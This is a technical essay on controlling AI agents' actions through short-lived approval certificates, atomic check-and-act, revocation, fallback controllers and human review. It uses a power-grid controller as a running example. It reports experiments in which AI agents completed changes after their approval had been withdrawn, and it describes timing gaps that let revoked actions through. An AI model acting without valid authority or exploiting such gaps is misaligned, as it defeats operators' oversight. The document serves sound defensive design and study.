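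The model that proposes an action should not make the check itself. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on tasks whose instructions allowed a change only while its approval, and the conditions behind that approval, still held. When one of these changed partway through without notice, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without valid authority in 25 of 36 runs. A notice reduced this to one run. For Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, the notice reduced it only from 26 runs to 15, largely because the model often sent the change before the notice could arrive. Ordinary software therefore has to make the check, and it has to be the only route to the switches, because a model with its own connection can act without a certificate.

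### Checking and acting in one step

If a system checks first and acts afterwards, something can change in between. Fernandez (2026), in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, proves that a system built this way cannot guarantee that every action is still permitted when it happens. The proof constructs a sequence of three events:

1. The system checks an action while it is permitted, and records "allow".
2. Something outside the system's control changes the situation, so that the action is no longer permitted.
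3. The system acts on the recorded "allow".

Repeating the check just before acting still leaves a gap between the check and the action. Closing it requires making the two indivisible, for example with a lock or a database transaction that blocks outside changes until both are complete. The proof assumes that outside changes can come at any moment. The gap does no harm if nothing else is running. The requirement also applies when a person approves a request after a delay, because the situation may have changed in the meantime.

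In Santos-Grueiro's tests, one service held the approvals and another held the records to be changed. A program that rechecked both services just before acting refused all 15 changes whose approval had already been withdrawn, but let through all 15 whose approval was withdrawn just after the recheck. None of the 30 went through when the program needed a single-use reservation that the second service used up in the same step as the change. Santos-Grueiro chose the timing of the withdrawals, so the tests show that the gap between recheck and change exists, but not how often it would matter.

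Checking and acting in separate steps can also break a shared limit, as when two grid controllers both read that 5 MW remain and each disconnect 4 MW. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, note that ordinary database protection may miss such a conflict if the two actions change different records, such as transfers from two accounts that share one budget. In a test with 256 competing transfers, checking and acting separately let through about 79 on average, while every method that combined them into one step let through exactly 50. Locking the whole system would also prevent the conflict, but unrelated actions would have to wait. Peng and Wu's design locks only the limits that an action affects, so two grid controllers would wait for each other only if they shared a limit.

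Wu and colleagues set out what such a step must contain for a single action. A system may redeem an execution grant, meaning use it, only if:

- the record of the approval is genuine and its decision was "allow";
- the grant belongs to that record, gives no wider authority, and has not been used, revoked or allowed to expire;
- the action is identical to the approved one in every detail that affects the decision;
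- the current time is within the window;
- the rules have the same versions as at approval and still permit the action;
- the evidence and circumstances are those on which the approval rested, and every required item is still valid.

The system must then mark the grant as used and carry out the action in a single indivisible step. If it cannot do so, it must refuse. Wu and colleagues ran 100 races between using a grant and revoking it. Each race had one clear winner, and no action followed a completed revocation. Their test used a store in one computer's memory and a harmless action, which is much easier to control than a bank transfer or a switch in a distant substation.

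A lock can prevent changes to a ledger, but not to the flow on a power line. A generator may fail after the sensor takes its reading and before the switches open. Fernandez accepts that separate steps can be adequate where the limits are conservative, and the grid controller needs both methods. It can handle the ledger entry, the certificate's status and the order to the switches in one step, and leave a margin for changes in the flow.

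That margin can be small. If the newest reading is at most 0.1 seconds old and the switches take half a second to open, the flow can change for 0.6 seconds. At 0.5 MW per second, it can rise by 0.3 MW in that time. With another 1 MW allowed for meter error, the controller may act if the reading is below 98.7 MW.

The margin does not cover a sudden jump, but the fresh reading leaves much less time for one. If dangerous jumps occur at random about once an hour, the chance of one within 0.6 seconds is about 0.02%. If the controller relied on the original measurement until the end of the 24-second window, the chance would be about 0.7%, or 40 times as high.

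### How long the check takes

He and Yu timed their broker on live cloud services, with 5,000 trials of each of two kinds of request. One changed software running under Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines, and the other changed a firewall at Amazon Web Services (AWS). The table gives the typical time for each part in milliseconds.

| Part of the check | Kubernetes | AWS |
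|---|---|---|
| Verifying the signature and matching the request | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Reserving the certificate so that nobody can use it twice | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| Querying the live state | 12.10 | 85.30 |
| Obtaining temporary credentials | 12.10 | 46.70 |
| Recording the result | 0.55 | 1.42 |
| Total | 28.20 | 136.90 |

Cryptography takes up less than 1% of the total time on either platform. Most of the time is spent waiting for other services. He and Yu's earlier figure of 0.15 milliseconds covered only verifying a certificate, so it gave little indication of how long a complete check takes.

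The Kubernetes total would fit within the 100 milliseconds between the grid controller's decisions, and so would the slowest 1% of requests, which took 47 milliseconds or more. The AWS check would still be running when the next decision was due. Leaving out the live-state query would cut the typical AWS time to 51.6 milliseconds, but one request in a hundred would still take more than 166 milliseconds. With ten decisions a second, at least one would be late every ten seconds on average. The controller would also lose its live reading of the flow on the line.

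The grid controller therefore cannot query a distant service at every decision. The sensors have to send readings continuously, and the controller has to keep the newest one in its own memory, where comparing it with the limit takes far less than a millisecond. Each reading must include the time the sensor took it, so that the controller can reject one that is too old. A remote query would not necessarily return fresher data. He and Yu warn that cloud services may return outdated information because changes take time to spread through them.

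The second-largest delay is also avoidable. The program that makes the check can keep a permanent, protected connection to the switches, as long as the AI model can't access that connection. Without the query and the temporary credentials, the AWS check would take 4.9 milliseconds, most of it spent writing to a database. According to He and Yu, the broker is suitable for rare, high-risk changes but not for control loops that run in microseconds. A grid controller that decides every 100 milliseconds falls between these two cases, and this kind of check could work for it if the measurements are local.

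The broker also refused all the faulty requests in He and Yu's tests, which covered nine kinds of fault with 1,000 cases each. The faults included altered requests, reused certificates and outdated rules. The tests show that the checks work as designed, but they cannot reveal kinds of fault the designers did not think of.

### Clock error

The time check relies on at least two clocks, one that records when the window starts and one that the controller reads when it acts. The second clock must not belong to the program requesting the action, because that program could report a false time that falls inside the window. Peng and Wu's design uses the clock of the service that carries out the action.

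Even honest clocks disagree. Santos-Grueiro proves that if every clock is within ε of a common time, a permission meant to last for a time τ can remain usable for as long as

latest use = τ + 2ε

In the worst case, the first clock is fast by ε, so the recorded end of the window is ε too late. The controller's clock is slow by ε, so it reaches that time another ε late. With clocks accurate to 50 milliseconds, the 24-second certificate could last 24.1 seconds, and the flow could rise by another 0.05 MW, which hardly matters. With errors of one second, the certificate could last 26 seconds, and the flow could rise by 13 MW, which exceeds the 12 MW margin.

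The operator can prevent this by subtracting 2ε from the window. This makes little difference when the window is long, but with clocks accurate to 50 milliseconds, a 150-millisecond window would shrink to 50. Well-kept clocks are much more accurate. Santos-Grueiro estimated the difference between two cloud machines in the same zone at less than 0.85 milliseconds. A clock that has lost its time signal without anyone noticing is probably the greater danger.

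The grid controller can avoid most of the problem because it receives the same readings as the validators. It can start a stopwatch when the reading that supports a certificate arrives, and subtract from the window the longest time the reading could have spent in transit. Its clock then has to run at the right speed but doesn't have to agree with another clock. The stopwatch should be a counter that only moves forward, so that a correction to the time of day cannot lengthen the window.

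### When refusing is not safe

Refusing a database change is usually safe because the data stay as they were and the agent can ask again. The agent may also have another permitted way to finish its work. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, coding agents repaired a program and tried to publish the repair after the owner had withdrawn approval for the live version. The use-time check blocked them. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 then published to a separately approved test version in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. Without the check, the agents changed the live version in all 12 runs.

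A car keeps moving if its controller withholds a steering command, and a disturbance on the power grid may spread while the controller does nothing. In such systems, the fallback has to be an action prepared in advance.

Simplex is a design of this kind from the 1990s. As Wu and colleagues summarise it, an advanced but not fully verified controller runs the system while a trusted monitor checks that the system stays within safe limits. If the monitor can no longer confirm this, a simpler, verified controller takes over. The advanced controller can therefore be an AI model whose reasoning nobody can check, as long as the monitor and the simple controller are sound. In a system with certificates, the lack of a valid certificate is another reason to switch.

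The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. Suppose a car travels at 25 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and the simple controller can brake at 6 metres per second squared. The car needs 25² / (2 × 6), or 52.1 metres, to stop. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the switch takes another 0.1 seconds, the car may travel 5 metres before it starts to brake, so it needs 57.1 metres in all.

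Even that is too little if the advanced controller accelerates in the meantime. At 3 metres per second squared, the car would reach 25.6 metres per second after 0.2 seconds and cover slightly more ground. It would then need 59.7 metres. The monitor must therefore take control away once the gap is no more than 59.7 metres, even if the advanced controller is about to brake. The general condition is:

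distance to danger > worst movement before the switch + distance the fallback needs

The fallback can also come too late on the grid. Suppose a disturbance will spread after one second and the switches take half a second to open. The controller then has half a second to order the fallback. If its certificate has just failed the check, it could start a new vote, but that takes 400 milliseconds when all goes well. It would be safer to order the fallback at once than to wait for a vote that might fail.

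The fallback should not depend on whatever has just failed. If the meter on the neighbouring line stops working, the controller cannot use a fallback that needs its reading. Engineers might instead find two circuits, with a total load of 4 MW, that are safe to disconnect regardless of the load on the neighbouring line. The operator would then have to reserve 4 MW of the 20 MW limit for them, because the controller could otherwise use the whole limit under its certificates.

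The model also cannot invent a fallback when an action is refused. Wu and colleagues treat a milder version of a refused action as a new action that needs its own approval, and they require the operator to specify in advance what a safe mode permits and when the system may enter it. The operator also needs a rule for leaving safe mode. If the controller returned to normal after a single reading below the limit, it might switch back and forth as the flow hovered around the limit. Requiring a new certificate and several seconds of good readings would prevent this.

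### Lost connections

A controller that loses its connection may not receive notice that the operator has revoked a certificate. The broker in He and Yu's paper checks the revocation status every five seconds and uses each result for at most five seconds. If no new result arrives by then, it rejects every request, as it did in all 1,000 tests of this fault. A revoked certificate could still pass for a few seconds, until the last result expires.

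This rule suits cloud software better than the grid. A storm that damages power lines may also cut communications, so the controller would switch to its fallback just when a disturbance was most likely. The operator could instead let the controller keep using its current certificate until the window ends, provided that its own sensors still work, but would have to accept that a revocation might have no effect for up to 24 seconds. That may be better if the fallback is weak, but the operator has to decide beforehand.

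A lost connection also prevents two controllers from consulting a shared ledger, but they can reserve parts of the limit in advance. If two grid controllers each reserve 10 MW, both can continue within their shares while disconnected. One may run out while the other still has unused capacity. Nobody can safely reassign a disconnected controller's share, because that controller may already have used it.

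The connection to the switches can fail as well, after the controller has sent an order but before it receives confirmation. He and Yu's broker gives each request a fixed identifier, so that it can check later whether the change happened and a repeated request does not take effect twice. They simulated 50 crashes. In the 25 that came before the broker had sent the change, no change took place. In the 25 that came during or just after sending, the broker established the outcome each time and made no change twice. If a service provides no way to check, the broker treats the certificate as used. The grid controller should likewise count the megawatts as disconnected until a measurement shows that the customers still have power.

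## What happens when the model, the rules or the facts change

A certificate is stale when its grounds no longer hold, whether or not its validity window has ended. The window allows for ordinary drift, such as a gradual rise in the flow on the grid controller's neighbouring line. It does not allow for an engineer installing a new model, an operator lowering the line's limit, or a technician finding that the meter reads too low. After any of these events, the operator has to decide whether to revoke, recheck or keep the existing certificates.

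| What changed | How the operator can notice | What to do with existing certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A fingerprint of the model's files differs from the one in the certificate | Keep them if the validators approved every permitted action whatever the model chose; revoke them if the approval relied on the old model's behaviour |
| Rules | The rule version differs from the one in the certificate | Keep them if the new rules allow everything they permit; otherwise narrow or revoke them |
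| Evidence | A newer measurement contradicts it, or one of its assumptions fails | Recheck them, and use the fallback meanwhile if a mistake would be grave |
| Standing of a validator | Its error rate rises, or someone steals its signing key | Recount the votes without it; recheck if the quorum fails |

In He and Yu's Sovereign Assurance Boundary, a program monitors the ledger, the validators and the broker for changes. It removes a validator from the panel if the validator's accuracy, or its rate of agreement with the others, falls below a threshold. If measurements stop arriving, the airlock refuses new requests that depend on them. The program cancels certificates already issued when there is a new version of the rules, a leaked key or a live intrusion, or when an operator undoes a change by hand. A manual reversal is a useful signal because the operator has probably seen a problem that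 the automatic monitoring missed.

Cancelling certificates may not be enough if the process that issued them is at fault, because the agent can ask again and may have a new certificate within a second. He and Yu therefore distinguish revocation, which stops the broker from using existing certificates, from suspension, which stops the airlock from issuing new ones for a kind of action.

### Testing a certificate against new rules

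A certificate stays safe after a rule change if the new rules still allow everything it permits. Loosening a rule therefore doesn't require recalling certificates, but tightening one may.

Suppose the grid operator raises the limit on disconnections from 20 to 25 MW. The existing certificate stays safe, and the only loss is that the controller cannot use the extra 5 MW until the next renewal. If the operator instead lowers the limit to 15 MW, the certificate permits disconnections that the rules now forbid. A certificate for at most 10 MW in total would still comply with the lower limit.

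Many rule changes loosen some permissions and tighten others. New rules might permit circuit 11 and stop permitting circuit 7. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, counts one set of permissions as no more permissive than another only if that is true in every respect, such as amounts, resources and degree of autonomy, so many pairs of rule books cannot be ranked. The test still works because it compares the new rules with the certificate, not with the old rules, so a certificate that never covered circuit 7 passes.

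He and Yu's broker uses a cruder test. It compares the version number in the certificate with the current one and rejects the certificate if they differ, so even loosening a rule cancels every certificate. This wastes votes, but it doesn't require software that can interpret the rules.

Loosening a rule can also make a certificate's window too long. If the operator lets a factory beside the neighbouring line increase its demand more quickly, the flow might rise by 1 MW per second instead of 0.5. The new rule forbids nothing that the certificate permits, but the window should now be 12 seconds instead of 24. The test therefore has to cover the rules that the safety argument relies on as well as the rules about disconnecting customers.

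Tightening a rule does not always require a new vote. Suppose the operator lowers the line's limit from 100 to 95 MW. The validators approved disconnections at any flow below 100 MW, which includes every flow below 95 MW, so the issuer can use the old votes to sign a narrower certificate. The line carried 88 MW when measured, so the new window is (95 − 88) / 0.5 = 14 seconds. If the limit changes ten seconds after the measurement, four seconds remain, which is enough time for a 400-millisecond vote on a full replacement.

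### Testing a certificate against a new model

A certificate remains safe under a new model if the validators verified the permitted actions without assuming which ones the model would choose. The grid certificate meets this condition if every permitted combination of circuits is safe. A poor new model might disconnect the wrong customers, but it could not overload the line while staying within the certificate.

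When the model changes, a certificate becomes stale if it rests on the old model's measured behaviour. A record of 9,990 correct choices in 10,000 simulated disturbances applies only to the weights that were tested, and retraining changes those weights. A proof about a network's whole decision rule, such as the one for vancomycin, becomes stale for the same reason.

Some certificates depend on the model in ways that are easy to overlook. Suppose the flow has a 1% chance of crossing its limit during a window, and the operator accepts this because the controller disconnects anyone in only one window in 50. If the two events are unrelated, the risk of a harmful disconnection is at most 0.02%. A new model that disconnects someone in one window in five raises that figure to 0.2%, even though every action it takes is on the approved list.

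Recognising a new model can also be difficult. An operator that runs its own controller can detect a change by computing a fingerprint of the model's files, but one that calls a model over the internet may receive a changed model under the same name. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* counts an agent's instructions, memory, tools and helpers among the things that determine its behaviour, and points out that an approval can lose its basis even when all of these stay the same. For example, a coding agent that moves from testing a program to publishing it has the same model and tools, but its mistakes now reach the public.

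A fingerprint of everything would change whenever the agent stored a new memory, so many approvals would be cancelled over harmless changes. If the fingerprint covered only the tools, it would miss new instructions. The paper's alternative is to decide at the time of approval which kinds of change will leave the approval valid. The grid certificate might remain valid after a change of model but not after the addition of a new type of switch, and no certificate should remain valid after a change that weakens the monitor enforcing it. This seems practical for a small controller, whose engineers can list what might change. Nobody has yet measured how often such a list would cancel good approvals or keep bad ones.

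### Bad evidence and discredited validators

Shajari separates validity from applicability because evidence can be genuine and recent but no longer relevant. For example, a report on a trading agent may be authentic and in date but cover only calm markets. When prices begin to swing, the report is still valid but no longer supports the agent's trading limits, so the system reduces them.

Other evidence turns out to have been wrong from the start. Suppose the validators allowed for no meter error, and a technician finds that the meter on the neighbouring line reads 3 MW too low. A reading of 88 MW then means a true value of 91 MW, so the margin is 9 MW and the window is 18 seconds. Certificates based on measurements more than 18 seconds old are stale, and the rest must expire earlier. Renewing the certificates is not enough, because the controller reads the same meter just before it acts.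 Its threshold for that reading, which was 98.7 MW with a 1 MW allowance for meter error, must fall to 96.7 MW.

When a validator loses its standing, the operator can recount the remaining approvals. For example, three approvals worth 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 pass a threshold of 2.5, but removing any one of them brings the total below it. A recount is not enough if the discredited validator held a veto, because not using the veto counted as a finding that it saw no grave danger, and the other panel members may not have looked for that danger.

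An ordinary upgrade to a validator is no reason to recall existing certificates, because the old version cast the votes. An upgrade that corrected an error is a reason if the error could have affected those votes. For such cases, He and Yu provide a "replay sweep", in which a program re-evaluates recent certificates under the updated policy. A bad grid certificate's 24-second validity window will probably have ended by the time a sweep finds it, so the sweep mainly helps identify which past disconnections to investigate. It is more useful for approvals that last for hours or days.

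### Revocation epochs

To revoke certificates, He and Yu use a single counter, called the revocation epoch, rather than a circulated list of withdrawn certificates. Each certificate contains the counter's value at the time the issuer signed it, and the broker rejects any certificate whose value differs from the current one. Raising the counter from 41 to 42 therefore cancels every certificate containing 41, and the broker needs only the current number to check for revocation.

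In Shajari's trading example, a system approves an order under epoch 41 and places it in a queue. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, which raises the epoch to 42. The program that takes orders from the queue refuses the order, although nobody has edited a rule. In Shajari's design, the epoch changes only when the agent's authority changes, so a test report that confirms the existing limits does not cancel earlier approvals. The design passed scripted tests with a simulated trading service, which is evidence that the mechanism works in one setting.

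Changing a single counter cancels good certificates along with bad ones. A faulty meter at one substation would put every controller in the country on its fallback. Separate counters for each region and type of action would limit the effect, and He and Yu's triggers can apply to a single region, service or class of action. All the brokers that share a counter must hold the same number. They need a consensus procedure only when that number changes, so the procedure does not delay every decision.

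### How long a stale certificate stays usable

After a change, the time for which a controller can go on using a stale certificate has a simple limit:

exposure ≤ the shorter of the remaining window and the revocation delay

He and Yu measured their broker's revocation delay by issuing certificates, holding them in a queue, raising the epoch and timing how long the broker took to start refusing them. With the broker checking every five seconds, the delay averaged 2.6 seconds and never exceeded 5.2. The average is about half the interval between checks, as expected when changes come at random moments.

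With that delay, the grid controller would make about 26 decisions on average, and at most 52, after the operator raised the epoch. Without revocation, if the change came just after the issuer signed the certificate, the controller could keep using it for 23.6 seconds and make 236 decisions. Most of these decisions would disconnect nobody, and in either case the ledger would keep the total load disconnected below 20 MW.

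The benefit of revocation depends on the window's length. A four-second certificate would usually expire before a slow revocation reached the controller, so revocation would add little. An eight-hour approval covers 288,000 decisions, and the difference between 52 and 288,000 makes revocation essential.

The measured delay leaves out the time between a change in the facts and the moment somebody raises the epoch, although the grid is already exposed during that time. If the operator takes 30 seconds to discover a faulty meter, every certificate in force when the fault occurred will have expired by then, but the validators will have issued new ones from the same bad readings. A short certificate lifetime protects the grid only if the validators take the change into account in their next vote.

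The broker's temporary credentials can also outlast the certificate. They remain usable for 60 seconds under Kubernetes and for 15 minutes at AWS, the shortest period AWS offers. The broker limits each credential to the approved operation and resource and does not give it to the agent. But if one leaked, revoking the certificate would not cancel it. To work out how long they are exposed, operators have to include the lifetime of the longest-lived permission in the chain.

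Faster revocation is possible. In the prototype of the Sovereign Assurance Boundary, a new epoch reached the brokers within 12.4 milliseconds 95% of the time, though all the programs ran on one workstation. The later broker took a median of 2.4 milliseconds to fetch the epoch over a cloud network when it had no stored answer. A grid controller with an equally fast connection could fetch the epoch before every decision and cut its exposure to roughly one decision. It would then depend on that connection ten times a second, and a thousand such controllers would send 10,000 queries a second instead of 200.

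### Shorter lifetimes on the web

The web is moving towards shorter certificate lifetimes. A web certificate confirms that whoever runs a site controls its domain name, and browsers check it before opening a secure connection. The CA/Browser Forum (2025), where browser makers and certificate issuers set the rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47. According to UW–Madison's *SSL/TLS Certificate* (2025), the limit is 200 days from 15 March 2026, 100 days from 15 March 2027 and 47 days from 15 March 2029. Hicks confirmed in *47 day certificates* in November 2026 that the 200-day limit is in force.

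The ballot also cuts the period for which an issuer may reuse proof that someone controls a domain, from 398 days to 10 (Wilson, 2025, *Voting Period Begins*). Under the old limits, a certificate could rest on a check made 398 days before its issue and then last another 398 days, so the evidence could be 796 days old when the certificate expired. Under the final limits, it can be at most 57 days old. Reducing the certificate's lifetime alone would have left the evidence up to 445 days old.

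Web certificates can be revoked too, but many browsers accept a certificate when they cannot check whether the issuer has revoked it. An attacker who steals one may be able to use it until it expires. This is good evidence that a system should not rely on revocation alone. It is weaker evidence about the right lifetime for an AI system's permissions, because a web certificate does not certify that an action is safe. Short lifetimes also depend on automation, because a site will need about eight certificates a year instead of one, and installing them by hand would be a burden.

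### Rechecking only what a change affects

Revoking every certificate after each change is safe but wasteful. *Matoi* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that records which facts an analysis used and repeats the analysis only if one of them changes. It treats permission as a separate question that must be answered again every time.

In Wang's example, an agent plans to refund a customer 73 dollars and notify the company's helpdesk. The company's limit is 80 dollars.

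| Change after the analysis | Is the analysis still right? | May the agent go ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes the colour theme of a dashboard | Yes | Yes, if the current permission checks pass |
| The refund becomes 50 dollars | No, the system must repeat it | Yes, if the approval allows for a different amount |
| The notification would go outside the company | No | No |
| The company lowers its limit to 40 dollars | Yes | No |
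| Engineers replace the program that runs the workflow | Perhaps | Only if the approval allows for a replacement |

Wang compared ways of handling such changes in 35 constructed cases, six of which involved an action that should have gone ahead. Checking only that the action had the same identity let through eight of the 29 actions that should have been blocked. Requiring every recorded fact to be unchanged let through none of the 29, but blocked three of the six that should have gone ahead. The selective method decided all 35 cases correctly and attempted six analyses, compared with 22 for a method that ran a new analysis each time. Wang wrote both the cases and the expected answers, so the result shows that the method is consistent but doesn't show how it would perform on unfamiliar software.

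The main danger is a fact that nobody recorded. Suppose a hidden setting makes the refund program also export customer data. If the analysis never listed that setting, the system won't detect when it is switched on, and the old analysis will still appear to apply. Wang included one such case separately, and the method did not catch it. For the grid, the unrecorded fact might be that a maintenance switch connects two lines the validators treated as separate.

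The savings were also small. In a controlled comparison, reusing earlier results reduced the total work by 3.49% in one programming language and 1.79% in another. An earlier test with real processes avoided 12.5% of the analyses that a simpler cache performed, but the complete workflow was not reliably faster. Each of those analyses took a fraction of a millisecond. A vote by language models takes hundreds or thousands of times as long, so selective rechecking may save much more time when it avoids a vote. A grid operator would still gain little from selective rechecking, because the operator needs a new vote every few seconds anyway.

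### What a trial of the new version can establish

When a certificate rests on a model's behaviour, replacing the model requires new evidence, usually from a trial. Lanotte (2026), in *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, examines such trials for monitoring rules instead of models. For example, an AI might propose a new time limit for responding to low-oxygen alarms, which hospital staff must meet for at least 90% of alarms. The new rule runs alongside the old one without taking effect, and only alarms that occur after the rule is selected count as evidence. A conventional program adopts the rule once a statistical lower bound on its success rate reaches the required level.

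The trial cannot establish how the new rule will perform after its adoption. Two hospitals could have identical records up to the day the rule is adopted. In one, staff go on responding as before, while in the other a new shift pattern begins the next morning and responses slow down. The trial gives the same result in both, so no calculation from its data can tell them apart. A promise about future alarms must also assume that conditions stay similar, which a change of model, rule or environment puts in doubt.

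A good average can also hide failures in the cases that matter most. Lanotte simulated 30,000 alarms, about a tenth of them critical. Under a longer deadline, staff responded in time to 95.3% of all alarms but only 60.8% of the critical ones. A program that tested only the average adopted the longer deadline after 3,321 alarms, while one that also tested the critical alarms separately never adopted it.

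Separate testing takes a lot of evidence. Even if every response to a critical alarm succeeds, Lanotte's method needs 928 critical alarms to certify a 90% success rate. If one alarm in a hundred is critical, that takes about 92,800 alarms. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping as soon as they pass produces false approvals with an ordinary test. When the true rate was 89.9%, just below the requirement, the candidate passed such a test in 190 of 1,000 runs, but in none when the test used Lanotte's bound, which allows for repeated checks.

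A grid with ten serious disturbances a year would need 93 years to collect 928 of them, so the operator would have to either rely on simulated disturbances, which may leave out whatever makes real ones dangerous, or use certificates that do not depend on the model's behaviour. The second option seems much better where it is available.

Where it is not, the operator can replace the model in stages. The new model first runs beside the old one, without access to the switches. It then controls one substation with a limit of, say, 2 MW, and the operator widens its scope only if its results stay good. The old model keeps its certificates and can take over again. Staging limits the harm if conditions differ from those of the trial, but it does not prove that the new model is safe.

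### Actions already under way

Revocation may come when an action is half finished. In 60 of Wang's test runs, an administrator withdrew permission after an agent had paid a refund but before it had sent the notification. The system kept the refund and blocked the notification. Revocation cannot reverse a completed step, and a request already sent to another company's server may take effect after the permission has ended. To help staff investigate and correct the effects, He and Yu's ledger marks the certificates in these cases. On the grid, reconnecting customers would be a new action needing its own approval.

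Revoking a certificate partway through a sequence of actions can be more dangerous than letting the sequence finish. An engineer who moves customers from one line to another, for example, may close one switch and then open a second. A revocation between the two steps could leave the lines joined in a way that neither was designed for. The certificate should therefore specify which sequences the controller may abandon and which it must complete or reverse. The validators can examine the halfway states in advance, but nobody has time to do so during a disturbance.

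Judging such an action afterwards is a different question. Lanotte's program evaluates each alarm by the rule in force when the alarm began. In one test, staff responded six steps after an alarm, within the eight steps allowed at the time. Applying a three-step deadline afterwards would have turned this success into a failure. The principle is fair to whoever acted under the old rule, but it doesn't justify letting a dangerous action continue.

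### Recalling many certificates at once

A recall can overload the validators. Suppose 1,000 grid controllers renew their certificates every 12 seconds, which requires about 83 votes a second, and the validators can complete 100 a second. If the operator revokes every certificate at once, 1,000 requests arrive together and take ten seconds to clear. The average controller spends five seconds, or 50 decisions, on its fallback, and the last one spends ten seconds. Without a recall, ordinary renewals would have replaced every certificate within about 12 seconds. The recall is worthwhile only if acting on stale certificates is worse than several seconds of fallback across the whole grid.

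Waiting also uses up a new certificate's validity window. If a controller takes its measurement at the moment of the recall and its request waits ten seconds, the certificate arrives with less than 14 of its 24 seconds left. The controller then has to renew sooner, which adds to the queue. To avoid this, it should take the measurement when the validators are ready for it. Human review would be far slower. He and Yu list switching to human approval as one response to an incident, but 1,000 reviews at three minutes each would take 50 hours of work.

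An operator can reduce the load by revoking only the certificates that fail the relevant test, starting with those that permit the largest or least reversible actions. Spare capacity also helps, since at 200 votes a second instead of 100, the queue would clear in five seconds.

A planned change does not require a recall. If the operator announces a lower limit at least 24 seconds before it takes effect, the issuer can immediately stop signing certificates that don't satisfy both the old and new limits. Every certificate signed before the announcement will have expired by the time the new limit applies. An approval that lasts eight hours would need eight hours' notice.

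## What human review adds and where it fits

A person cannot keep up with a controller that decides every 100 milliseconds, but can approve its limits beforehand, decide the cases the validators cannot settle, and audit a sample of its certificates afterwards.

| Place of review | What a person may catch that validators miss | Example on the grid | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving limits beforehand | A wrong rule | The rule caps the megawatts but lets the controller cut off the same district every evening | Whoever signed the limits |
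| Deciding exceptions | Missing context | A clinic has moved to circuit 9, and no database shows it | Whoever decided the case |
| Auditing samples afterwards | An error that all the models share | Every validator misreads the same abbreviation in a circuit's description | The auditor, and the manager who receives the findings |

Validators check whether actions follow the rules, so even a perfect panel will approve every harmful action that a bad rule permits. Someone also has to check whether the rules themselves are right.

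Adding validators that read the same record cannot make up for missing information either. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that when two situations call for different verdicts but leave identical records, a monitor that reads only the record must give the same verdict in both, and so will be wrong in one. For example, an invented reference can look exactly like a real one, and only a search of the literature will tell them apart. The proof also applies to a person who sees only what the validators saw. A reviewer adds information by going outside the record, for instance by telephoning the substation. A program that reads a second, independent meter can sometimes do the same.

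*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) suggests that human reviewers should look for missing information. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through a range of AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show that a person would have noticed them. But a reviewer who knows what a complete file contains can at least ask for anything missing.

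Human reviewers also differ from each other more than AI reviewers do. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Pairs of AI reviewers shared 21.0% of their points, while pairs of human reviewers shared 3.1%. A second human reviewer is therefore more likely than a second AI reviewer to raise something new.

The accountability in the table's last column matters because a model cannot be held to account. Li and colleagues describe an Air Canada chatbot that told a passenger they could claim a discounted fare after the trip, which the airline did not allow. A tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A signature on a standing limit shows in advance who is responsible for that limit. Holding the signer responsible is fair only if they had the evidence and time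 to judge the limit and the power to refuse it, which some laws on human oversight also require.

### Why people cannot approve each certificate

The grid controller needs about 153 certificates an hour. At three minutes each, a reviewer can manage 20. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the general condition for careful review:

number of items × time per item ≤ reviewers' available time

The work comes to 153 × 3 = 459 minutes every hour. Eight reviewers working without a break would have 480 minutes, so hiring more people could solve this part of the problem for one controller.

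Having eight reviewers, or even 800, would not solve the other part of the problem, because each certificate would still expire before its review ended. A three-minute review that starts with the measurement ends 156 seconds after the 24-second window has closed. For a certificate to still be valid when the review ends, its window would have to be longer than 180 seconds. With a flow that can rise by 0.5 MW per second, that requires a margin of more than 90 MW, so the neighbouring line would have to carry less than 10 MW.

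A ten-second glance would fit within each validity window and leave 14 seconds of it. The reviewer would therefore have to approve a certificate every 14 seconds, or 257 an hour, which would take 43 minutes of every hour. The evidence on whether anyone can catch errors at that pace is poor.

### Standing approval with short certificates inside it

A certificate expires when its shortest-lived condition does, so the solution is to separate the conditions by how quickly they change. The flow on the neighbouring line changes within seconds, but the list of circuits that supply hospitals may not change for weeks. A person can approve the slow-changing conditions for hours at a time, while machines can check the fast-changing ones every few seconds.

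| | Standing approval | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | A person | The validators and the issuing program |
| How long it lasts | Eight hours | 24 seconds |
| What it settles | Which ten circuits the controller may disconnect, the 20 MW total, the 100 MW line limit, the assumed maximum rate of change, the fallback | Whether disconnection is safe at the present flow and load |
| What ends it early | A change in the wiring, the rules or the customers affected | A change in the flow, or the end of the standing approval |

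The issuing program may sign a certificate only if the standing approval allows everything in it, and the certificate may not outlast the standing approval. The 20 MW total carries over from one certificate to the next.

This makes the reviewer's work manageable. A reviewer who looks after 20 controllers has 24 minutes for each in an eight-hour shift, instead of three minutes for each certificate. The reviewer can use that time to read maintenance notices, call a substation and ask what would happen on an unusually hot evening.

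A formula from Li and colleagues gives an idea of how often a person should look again. If each step is correct with probability p, given that the earlier ones were, and the operator wants a probability of at least τ that every step since the last check was correct, then

steps between checks = ln τ / ln p, rounded down

If 99.99% of certificates are sound and τ is 90%, the answer is 1,053 certificates, or about seven hours. If only 99.9% are sound, it falls to 105 certificates, or 41 minutes. An eight-hour approval therefore requires very reliable validators. Nobody has measured p, the share of certificates that are sound, for a system like the grid controller, so the operator should probably start with short approvals and lengthen them as audits provide evidence that the validators are reliable.

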